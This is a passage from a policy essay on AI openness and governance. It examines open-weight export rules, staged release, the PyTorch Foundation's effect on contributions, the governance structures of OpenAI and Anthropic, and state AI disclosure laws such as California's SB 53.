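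The draft exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. The exemption is partly practical, since no export rule could bring K3's weights back to China. The controls would matter for future models. If officials refused licences for the best of them, foreigners could still pay to use those models but could not download them, and would again depend on their suppliers. This had not happened by November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

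The United States has no general ban on publishing or downloading weights. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models. In 2026 officials discussed restricting Chinese ones, but this had not become policy by late July. State disclosure laws mainly require large developers to publish safety information. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give the government early access to their best models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. After the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, however, a Lawfare analysis concluded that a licensing system existed in practice.

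American policy is therefore stricter on closed domestic models than on open foreign ones. The government can examine an American model before release and order its developer to withdraw it, but it usually gets access to a Chinese open-weight model at the same time as the public. CAISI, the government's testing centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. By then a warning could help defenders prepare but could not affect the decision to release.

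### Between full release and none

Staged release is the oldest compromise. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3, and Z.ai two weeks with GLM-5.3. What matters is whether anyone can put protection in place during the delay. If defenders deploy protection at a rate $\mu$ and adversaries find substitutes at a rate $\lambda_S$, Commey gives the probability that a defender is ready before both the adversaries and the public have the model, when the delay lasts $\tau$ years, as

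$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

In Commey's main example ($\mu = 2.5$ and $\lambda_S = 0.95$), a two-week delay gives a 9% chance and a three-month delay a 42% chance. Z.ai's two weeks were probably enough to test the model but not to repair much of the software it could attack. A longer delay helps little if defenders are slow. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda_S = 4$, even a year gives only an 11% chance. Commey therefore recommends tying release to results, such as tested repairs to important software, instead of a date.

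Developers can also restrict access by user. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. For emergencies like the one at Hugging Face, Commey suggests either a service for identified responders that logs their activity, or a model that responders vet beforehand and keep on their own servers. Both options would help large organisations more than the scattered volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software.

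Another possibility is to publish the weights with safeguards, even though experts can remove them. Safeguards that stop only casual misuse still have some value, provided that they don't block too many legitimate users. In Commey's main example, publishing a model with such safeguards is much better than publishing one with minimal restrictions.

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding model by model, allowing more openness when developers have shown that they can keep the risks low. They point out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight language models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, so a single rule for "open weights" would cover systems with very different abilities. Their approach would leave most open models alone and focus on the few near the frontier.

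Testing still needs somebody to set the threshold and apply it to everyone. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Amodei wrote that tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China to take part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from them as anyone else.

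## PyTorch: what changed when Meta gave up control

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Moonshot alone decides what goes into its next model. In 2022 Meta gave up some of this kind of control over PyTorch, software that much AI research depends on.

PyTorch is a framework for building neural networks. A programmer describes a model in code, and PyTorch calculates how to adjust the weights during training and translates the computations into instructions for the chips. Meta, then called Facebook, released it in 2016 for anyone to use and modify. Yue and Nagle (2025) report in *Igniting Innovation* that almost 70% of machine-learning papers with published code use it. Meta's employees have written about 71% of the changes to the code.

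On September 12, 2022, Meta announced that it was handing PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. The new foundation's first board had members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Linux Foundation, 2022). In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*, Meta promised that the transfer would not change the code or how developers worked on it.

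PyTorch's code was already free when Meta gave up control, so only its governance changed. That makes it a rare test of how outsiders respond to a change in control alone. Companies usually give up control of a technology at the same time as they grant access to it, which makes it hard to tell which change outsiders are responding to.

### Access, control and hold-up

PyTorch's licence gave everyone access rights, but until September 2022 Meta held the control rights. Meta could decide which chips PyTorch would support and how the software's internal design would change.

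Those decisions matter a great deal to a company that makes AI chips. Few customers will buy a chip that runs PyTorch badly, so the company's engineers have to write software that performs PyTorch's basic calculations on the chip and manages its memory. This software has little use elsewhere, and a change in PyTorch can break it. A contract offers little protection because nobody knows in advance which changes will matter. The chip maker therefore faces the same hold-up problem as Celera's customers did. Whoever controls PyTorch can threaten to drop support for the chip unless the chip maker gives something in return. A chip maker that expects this may not invest.

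Suppose the work costs $c$ and is worth $V$ to the investor if the technology's owner cooperates, but only $d$ if the owner does not. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the investor ends up with

$$d + \frac{V-d}{2} - c.$$

If the work costs \$10 million and is worth \$15 million, a chip maker with nothing to fall back on ($d = 0$) loses \$2.5 million. An application developer, such as a company that builds a translation service with PyTorch, is safer because it uses only PyTorch's standard commands, which rarely change much, and the licence lets it keep using the code whatever Meta does. If it would still get \$13 million of the value after a dispute, it earns \$4 million. With these numbers, investing is profitable as long as $d$ is more than \$5 million.

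Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that sharing control would encourage contributions from chip makers more than from application developers or cloud providers. They also expected Meta to contribute less, since a company has less reason to invest in something it no longer controls. On this theory, transferring control shifts the incentive to invest from one party to another, so total investment can rise or fall.

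An open licence lets unhappy users copy the code and develop their own version, called a fork. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, interviewed ten outside contributors to PyTorch and two similar projects. One contributor said that several companies forked a Hugging Face program after Hugging Face switched it to a more restrictive licence, and that this "would never have happened at a foundation project". But a fork does little to help a chip maker whose customers keep using the original.

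The interviews also suggest that Meta was not a very threatening owner. An engineer who had worked on PyTorch for a chip maker described regular private meetings with Meta's team, and said that Meta also wanted PyTorch to run well on the chip maker's products. Another contributor said that nothing about PyTorch would have revealed that it came from Facebook. However, all ten interviewees had chosen to contribute to projects that one company controlled, so the sample did not include anyone who had stayed away because of that control.

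### Who contributed more after the transfer

Yue and Nagle collected the changes to PyTorch's code between April 2020 and September 2023. Of the 4,138 contributors, 1,402 worked for Meta and 569 for other companies. Yue and Nagle also collected data on TensorFlow, Google's competing framework. Across the two frameworks, 964 contributors worked for 72 outside firms.

The paper records whether each person contributed any code in each month. It treats April to September 2022 as a transition period, because Meta and the Linux Foundation had agreed on the transfer in principle that spring and privately told a few companies. The table shows the share of each group that was active in an average month, calculated from the paper's estimates.

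| Contributors to PyTorch | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside firms | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Application developers and cloud providers | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that outside firms' participation rose by about 25%, but they divided the increase by the later level. Dividing by the starting level, as is usual, gives a rise of about 35%. All of the increase came from chip makers, whose participation doubled. Google counts as a chip maker here because almost all its contributions were meant to make PyTorch work on its own AI chips.

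Yue and Nagle compared these changes using difference-in-differences, the method also used in the study of DuPont's mice. Participation by outside firms rose 3.1 percentage points more than participation by people with no known company, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The result for chip makers is much firmer. Their participation rose 10.2 points while that of the other outside firms fell 1.3, a difference of 11.5 points.

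The draft's abstract mentions a "small decrease" in Meta's contributions, while its introduction says that Meta's participation dropped sharply after the change. The drop was sharp only compared with a temporary peak during the transition, and Meta's employees ended up about as active as they had been before. Whether this counts as a decrease depends on the starting date of the comparison. Meta's activity had been rising, so when Yue and Nagle leave out the first year of data, they find a clear fall relative to people with no known company.

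By the paper's estimates, the average number of monthly contributors rose modestly, from about 310 before the transition to about 355 after it, and outside firms account for roughly half of the increase. The effect on the amount of code was probably smaller. Outside companies have written about 18% of all changes to PyTorch, so if they wrote 35% more, the total would grow by about 6%. A 9% fall in Meta's much larger contribution would cancel this out. Yue and Nagle therefore warn against promoting shared governance "at all costs".

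### Was the transfer responsible?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the AI boom that followed gave chip makers a strong reason to work on AI software. Yue and Nagle therefore compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google continued to control. If the boom explained chip makers' increased activity on PyTorch, they should also have become more active on TensorFlow relative to other firms. They gained only 1.8 points there, compared with 11.6 on PyTorch in the same analysis, so the general boom does not explain the remaining 9.8 points.

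But PyTorch was also winning users from TensorFlow. A chip maker that wanted to profit from the boom would have put its engineers on the more popular framework, whoever governed it. Yue and Nagle reply that very few individuals moved from one framework to the other, and that application developers left TensorFlow without doing more on PyTorch. This is only a partial answer, because a company can shift its effort by assigning different people, and a chip maker has more reason than an application developer to switch to the more popular framework.

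Much of the increase came before the public announcement, which helps rule out ChatGPT as the cause but also makes it less clear how the transfer could have caused it. Among chip makers without a seat on the first board, such as Intel and Apple, about 4% were active in an average month before the transition. That share rose to 14% during the transition and 19% afterwards, so about two-thirds of the increase came while the plan was still private. Some of these companies may have heard about the plan, since the Linux Foundation was recruiting members that spring, but Yue and Nagle had no record of which companies it approached. Any that hadn't heard must have had another reason to start work.

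They also checked whether chip makers were taking over work that Meta's employees had dropped. They divided the code into 158 areas and found that outside firms tended to do less where Meta did less, which makes it unlikely that the chip makers were only filling gaps.

PyTorch consists of dozens of collections of code, and the Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that it had taken technical control of only the main one. When the analysis is limited to that collection, the effect shrinks from 9.8 points to 6.3 and is only marginally distinguishable from zero. Google's work was almost all in a different collection. Yue and Nagle argue that outsiders saw the transfer as covering all of PyTorch. That is plausible, but if the theory is right, the effect should be strongest where control really changed.

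Meta and the outside firms are not entirely separate either. Yue and Nagle count the consultancy Quansight as an outside application developer, but Osborne and colleagues found that Meta paid it to work on PyTorch. Among the 25 companies with the most contributors, Quansight made more than half of the code changes that didn't come from Meta or the chip makers. The amount of work attributed to application developers therefore depends partly on Meta's budget. Quansight had only 22 contributors, though, so it can't have had much effect on the participation figures.

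There is strong evidence that chip makers became much more active, and moderate evidence that the transfer caused this. The pattern fits what hold-up predicts, whereas a general burst of publicity for PyTorch should have attracted application developers too. However, the study covers only one transfer, which affected every PyTorch contributor at the same time.

ProMarket, a website about competition policy, describes a broader analysis of 13,740 open-source AI projects. Outside contributions rose after a new company joined a project, in both company-led and community-governed projects, so one company's control evidently doesn't keep everyone away. But companies may prefer to join projects that are already growing, and the analysis did not examine projects that changed hands.

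### More code and faster progress

Yue and Nagle counted contributions and did not measure technical progress. A contribution can be anything from a typo fix to a new method of training across thousands of chips. Much of the chip makers' work made PyTorch run better on their own products. This could have sped up AI progress indirectly, by giving developers more chips to choose from and putting pressure on Nvidia to lower its prices, but nobody has measured whether it did.

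Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions fell after the transfer. Until March 2021 its chips were the only AI chips that PyTorch fully supported, and it had been contributing for years. Yue and Nagle suggest, but did not test, that Nvidia already had enough influence to feel safe and had less reason to invest once it had to share that influence with rivals. If so, sharing control may have helped the companies trying to catch up more than it helped the market leader.

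Two organisations with an interest in the study's result fund Nagle's laboratory. The Linux Foundation gains members when companies donate projects, and GitHub hosts PyTorch's code. Nagle (2025) lists grants since 2018 of about \$1.7 million from the Linux Foundation, shared with Karim Lakhani of the TopCoder experiment, and \$300,000 from GitHub. In May 2025, a month after the date of the draft, the Linux Foundation (2025) appointed Nagle as its advising chief economist. According to the draft, neither funder influenced the study, and its conclusion that the net gain was small does little to promote foundations. The draft was under review in September 2025, according to Nagle's list of publications.

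### Trust through shared power

Bostrom hoped that openness about goals and governance would make others more willing to trust a developer. PyTorch suggests that sharing control is another way to get companies to depend on a rival's technology. These companies could already read the code and follow most of the discussions about it, but Meta could still change course. The transfer reduced that risk by requiring Meta to get other companies' agreement on PyTorch's direction, so chip makers no longer had to trust Meta's intentions as much.

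Companies that relied on PyTorch now had to trust the board instead of Meta, and for some of them this was not obviously safer. Meta bought AI chips, whereas three other board members, AMD, Google and Nvidia, sold them or rented them out. A chip maker without a seat, such as Intel, had depended on a customer and now depended on a group that included three competitors. It could still take some comfort that those competitors had different interests and would have to agree with each other and with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon before they could shut anyone out.

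Meta also kept more power than the announcement implied. The board decides on business matters and broad strategy, while PyTorch's existing maintainers, many of them Meta employees, continued to run the technical work. Meta's own systems use the latest version of PyTorch directly, and Yue and Nagle note that as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to a change in the code. In practice, Meta could still veto individual changes. If the transfer did reassure chip makers, a credible limit on Meta's strategic decisions may have been enough.

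An AI company could not easily copy this arrangement for its main product. Meta sells advertising, and it gave up control of a tool it would keep using for free. A company that sells access to a model would give competitors a vote on its source of income. Shared governance is more realistic for the tools and standards that many AI companies need but none of them sells.

### How the foundation works now

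According to the PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026), the foundation had 33 member organisations in February 2026 and had expanded beyond PyTorch to host three other projects: vLLM, which runs trained models efficiently; DeepSpeed, which helps train large models; and Ray, which spreads work across many computers. A governing board oversees the foundation, and a Technical Advisory Council coordinates the projects. Mark Collier, who had helped found a similar organisation for cloud software, became executive director in February 2026.

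Members do not have equal influence. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that companies on the governing board vote on PyTorch's strategic direction and get early access to new features. Money is another source of influence. Testing every change to PyTorch costs more than \$1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), and Meta and Amazon pay the largest shares. Either could pressure the project by threatening to stop paying, which is one reason to welcome the council's plan to spread the cost among more companies.

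The council also has a working group that helps chip makers support new chips through separate add-ons, without changing PyTorch's code. In the earlier formula, this should raise $d$, the value a chip maker keeps if it falls out with whoever is in charge. A stable connection between PyTorch and the add-ons would protect chip makers even if one company regained control.

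## OpenAI and Anthropic: published missions and governance structures

Meta reassured chip makers by sharing its power over PyTorch with other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic instead published missions and unusual legal structures meant to hold them to those missions. They hoped that employees, donors, governments and the public would trust them to put the common good ahead of profit.

Outsiders can rely on such a promise if the rule is public, if they can check that the company follows it, and if the company cannot easily change it. A simple model shows how these three conditions work together. Suppose a company would gain $G$ by breaking its promise. Outsiders would notice with probability $p$, and the company would then lose $R$ in reputation and $L$ in legal penalties. It has a financial reason to keep the promise only if

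$$G \le p(R+L).$$

If nobody has seen the rule, breaking it doesn't hurt the company's reputation. If outsiders can't check, $p$ is close to zero. If the company can lawfully rewrite the rule, $L$ is zero. If $p$ is 0.8, $R$ is \$500 million and $L$ is zero, the company keeps its promise as long as breaking it would earn less than \$400 million. A company with nothing to sell can easily meet that condition, but one with a successful product may not. Early good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do later.

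As Bostrom argued, openness is not a credible commitment if a laboratory can reverse it at will, although he thought it could be reasonable to share early and close later. When he wrote, OpenAI was the laboratory best known for promising openness.

### What OpenAI promised to share

OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015, as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish and that it would share any patents with the world. The wording was more cautious in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it, which stated that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

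Three weeks later, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, told the other leaders in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing would help with recruitment in the meantime. Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, replied "Yup".

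Sutskever's plan was close to the one Bostrom considered reasonable, and Sutskever may well have been right about safety. But for eight years outsiders knew about the announcement and not about the plan to move away from it. OpenAI published the email only in March 2024, to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

OpenAI had given public hints before then. In its first tax filings it wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", and it dropped this wording from the filing for 2018. OpenAI was much clearer in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It wrote that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

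OpenAI first acted on that warning ten months later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had trained their own version with about \$50,000 of computing.

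Critics such as Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. The delay may have been unnecessary. But OpenAI had published a policy, explained what it was withholding and why, and released the full model once its concerns eased. Outsiders could check each step because they could see whether the weights were available.

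The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out important details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI had said in its Charter that it expected to publish less for safety reasons, but not for competitive ones. Sutskever told The Verge that sharing so much in the early years had been a mistake, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing advanced AI was unwise.

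Outsiders cannot tell how much of this secrecy serves safety and how much protects income, because the missing details would be the same in either case. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had already noted that it is hard to verify how much technical information a company shares. She proposed that the leading companies agree on joint publication guidelines, which would at least have given outsiders something to compare OpenAI's conduct with.

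### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources". In March 2019 it created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. An investment of \$10 million could earn at most \$1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also stated publicly that the non-profit's board was in charge and that most directors owned no shares in the company.

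On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned within five days. Sutskever and two of the outside directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their board seats.

The published structure showed outsiders that the board had the legal right to do this, but not that it needed the support of the staff and Microsoft for its decision to last. The employees also had a financial interest, since many were about to sell shares at a high price.

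They also could not judge whether the board had been right. Fortune describes the dismissal as reportedly due in part to safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly withheld information and the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation.

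Some critics objected to the structure itself. Fortune compared OpenAI's board to the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which took political positions that cost its owner, Unilever, a lot of money. Fried, a corporate governance expert, told the magazine that such directors "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them. On this view, OpenAI's board was too independent of the people whose money was at stake. People who wanted protection from investors saw that independence as the purpose of the structure.

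In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its non-profit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit would own shares in it. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

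OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. The Foundation appoints all the corporation's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

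The Foundation's control is weaker in practice than on paper because nearly all of its directors also sat on the corporation's board at the start. Directors who serve on both boards have little reason to use the Foundation's power to overrule their own decisions. OpenAI agreed to appoint at least two Foundation directors who don't serve on the corporation's board.

Musk had sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business. He had given OpenAI \$38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could have been forced to pay the foundation up to \$150 billion, Ruwitch (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit arm and was trying to slow a competitor.

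On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. The new structure stayed in place, and the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had misused donations or broken promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. It therefore remains unclear whether the 2015 announcement legally bound OpenAI.

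The attorneys general had more effect than the published mission or the lawsuit. They had legal power over OpenAI because it was a charity, and they didn't need to prove it had broken a promise to a particular donor. In the model above, they raised $L$.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020. They set up their company as a public benefit corporation, and in September 2023 they announced another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic described it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees also choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. Once the trust has chosen a majority, a chief executive who ignored the mission would answer to a board that investors mostly had not picked.

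Anthropic said it did not make the arrangement permanent because it considered the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. A large enough majority of shareholders could therefore change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since a permanent structure with a bad design or bad trustees could do a lot of harm. OpenAI's crisis two months later showed how badly an untested design can go wrong.

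But Anthropic did not say how large the majorities had to be. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who drafted the agreement gave more details, including that the trustees would get advance notice of certain important decisions, but did not publish the agreement itself. AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinised AI companies' safety practices, objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. The trust would have protected very little if Amazon and Google, both large investors, could together have reached the threshold, but a lot if the threshold was 85% and employees held a fifth of the votes.

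The public could check who sat on the board. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out from public records that the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. For almost five months, therefore, the trust had no majority in practice. It had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and the chief executive could normally break a tie.

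Three years after Anthropic announced the trust, PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, was also unable to predict who would control the company. It gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the share offering, but expected the offering documents to move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. It did not know whether the founders would get extra votes or whether the trust would keep its status.

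### What the share offering revealed

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the documents for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing included the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. The company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of shares.

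| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
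| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust elects four directors, and the general vote decides the other three. The founders control that vote through the Class F share, and issuing more shares cannot dilute their control. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders had never had extra votes before. Readers of the documents Anthropic published in 2023 could not have learned of this power, because it did not yet exist.

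Anthropic's founders have far more voting power than their financial stake alone would give them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders own about 10%. A majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F share, so four people who together own about 6% of the company can control the general vote. If the founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, the stake of those four will fall to just over 1%, but their voting power will not change.

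The founders' power has limits. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. According to a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a founder can lose membership of the founders' company by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Class F share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Reuters says successors count towards this number, so the share could remain in force after the founders have left.

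The trust's share has no expiry date, but others can still overrule the trust. In 2023, Anthropic said that large majorities of shareholders could do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule it with the employees' support. If that is right, the offering changed whom the trust protects against, because outside investors now have much less influence over it and the founders and staff have more.

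At OpenAI, the chief executive and the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and employees could get a similar result through a formal vote, which would be more orderly and would show what the staff wanted. But a trust meant to restrain the company's leaders is weaker if they can defeat it just by persuading their employees. Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival, as Rijo notes, so those most unhappy with the company may no longer have a vote.

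Even without an override, the trust's power is indirect. Popular AI (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, who supervise managers, who decide how to train and release models. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and none was known for work on AI safety. Their backgrounds matter less if their main task is to find good directors and resist pressure, but they will need expert advice to judge whether those directors are handling technical risks well.

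Anthropic defended founder control in the filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It gave examples of decisions that had given up income, such as restricting access to Mythos Preview and not building image or video generators. Shareholders with a majority of votes could press it to reverse such decisions. The founders have worked together for years. Their pledge to give away most of their wealth weakens the motive to put profit first, but not other motives, such as wanting to win or being too sure of their own judgement.

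Going public also made it easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue on this ground, so people harmed by a model cannot do so unless they own shares. Shareholders normally need 2% of the shares, which would be worth about \$25 billion at the \$70 to \$78 a share in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). For a listed company, \$2 million worth is enough. Many investors can therefore bring such a case now, although courts give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

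### Did publication build trust?

The table applies the three conditions to the main commitments.

| Commitment | Is the rule public? | Can outsiders check it? | How hard is it to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy of publishing research | Yes, in vague terms | They see what appears, not what is missing | OpenAI can change it at will |
| OpenAI Foundation's control, since 2025 | Main terms | Appointments are visible, most deliberations are not | OpenAI must notify two attorneys general |
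| Anthropic's trust, 2023 to October 2026 | Only in outline | Appointments were visible | A shareholder majority of undisclosed size could change it |
| Anthropic's trust, since the filing | Yes | Appointments are visible, most deliberations are not | Founders and employees can overrule it, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Founders' control of Anthropic | Yes | Yes, for shareholder votes | It lapses if too few founders remain |

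The governance rules at both companies are now fairly public. It is harder to check whether the companies follow them, because outsiders can see who sits on a board but not whether the directors ever stopped a risky project. Anthropic has started to publish an annual assessment of its own progress, and its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The trustees add a closing commentary, but they can comment only on what they know, and Anthropic chose the goals and graded its own work. Mowshowitz reports that the company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it, which would be a stronger check if they can publish what they find.

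Bostrom hoped that openness about goals and governance would make rivals less inclined to race. OpenAI's history gives little support for this. Its Charter made the kind of pledge he had in mind, promising that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Yet Anthropic's founders, despite their inside knowledge of OpenAI, left to build a competitor, and Musk founded another in 2023. OpenAI can also easily avoid the pledge, because it decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is. Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's account of the filing, will not slow down development unless the rest of the industry does too.

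Investors bought Anthropic's shares knowing they would have almost no say, but this is weak evidence that they trusted its mission, because they may have expected large profits. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites, and most of those companies had not promised to benefit humanity.

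Governments still used their own powers over companies with published governance structures. The attorneys general negotiated binding terms with OpenAI, and the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 even though Anthropic had a trust and a public mission.

Two companies are too few to rule out that publication builds trust, and nobody can observe how donors, staff or rivals would have behaved if OpenAI and Anthropic had published nothing. Publication probably helped both companies recruit people who cared about safety. It also helped critics, because Musk could quote the founding promises in court, AI Lab Watch could point to the missing threshold, and loops could notice the empty seat on the board. These are benefits of openness even when they reduce trust, because outsiders who know a structure's weaknesses can better judge how far to rely on it.

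## Disclosure laws for AI developers and the evidence on transparency and trust

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to publish about their missions and governance. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage serious risks, and can fine a company that breaks its own published rules. California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had set out the principles behind it.

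### What the three laws require

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of such models with less revenue have lighter duties.

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it handles catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which contains the text of the law, lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does next, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models that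 only its own staff use.

The company must then follow its framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California law requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. In 2025 British lawmakers could only complain that Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety report. A similar delay would now break California law if the model was above the law's threshold.

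A company can meet all these duties without sharing any code, training data or weights, and one of the ten topics is how it protects its unreleased weights from theft. It can also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely, with some important differences.

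| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | \$500 million | \$500 million | \$500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | \$1 million per violation | \$1 million, then \$3 million for repeats | \$1 million, then \$3 million for repeats |
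| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in the Act | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

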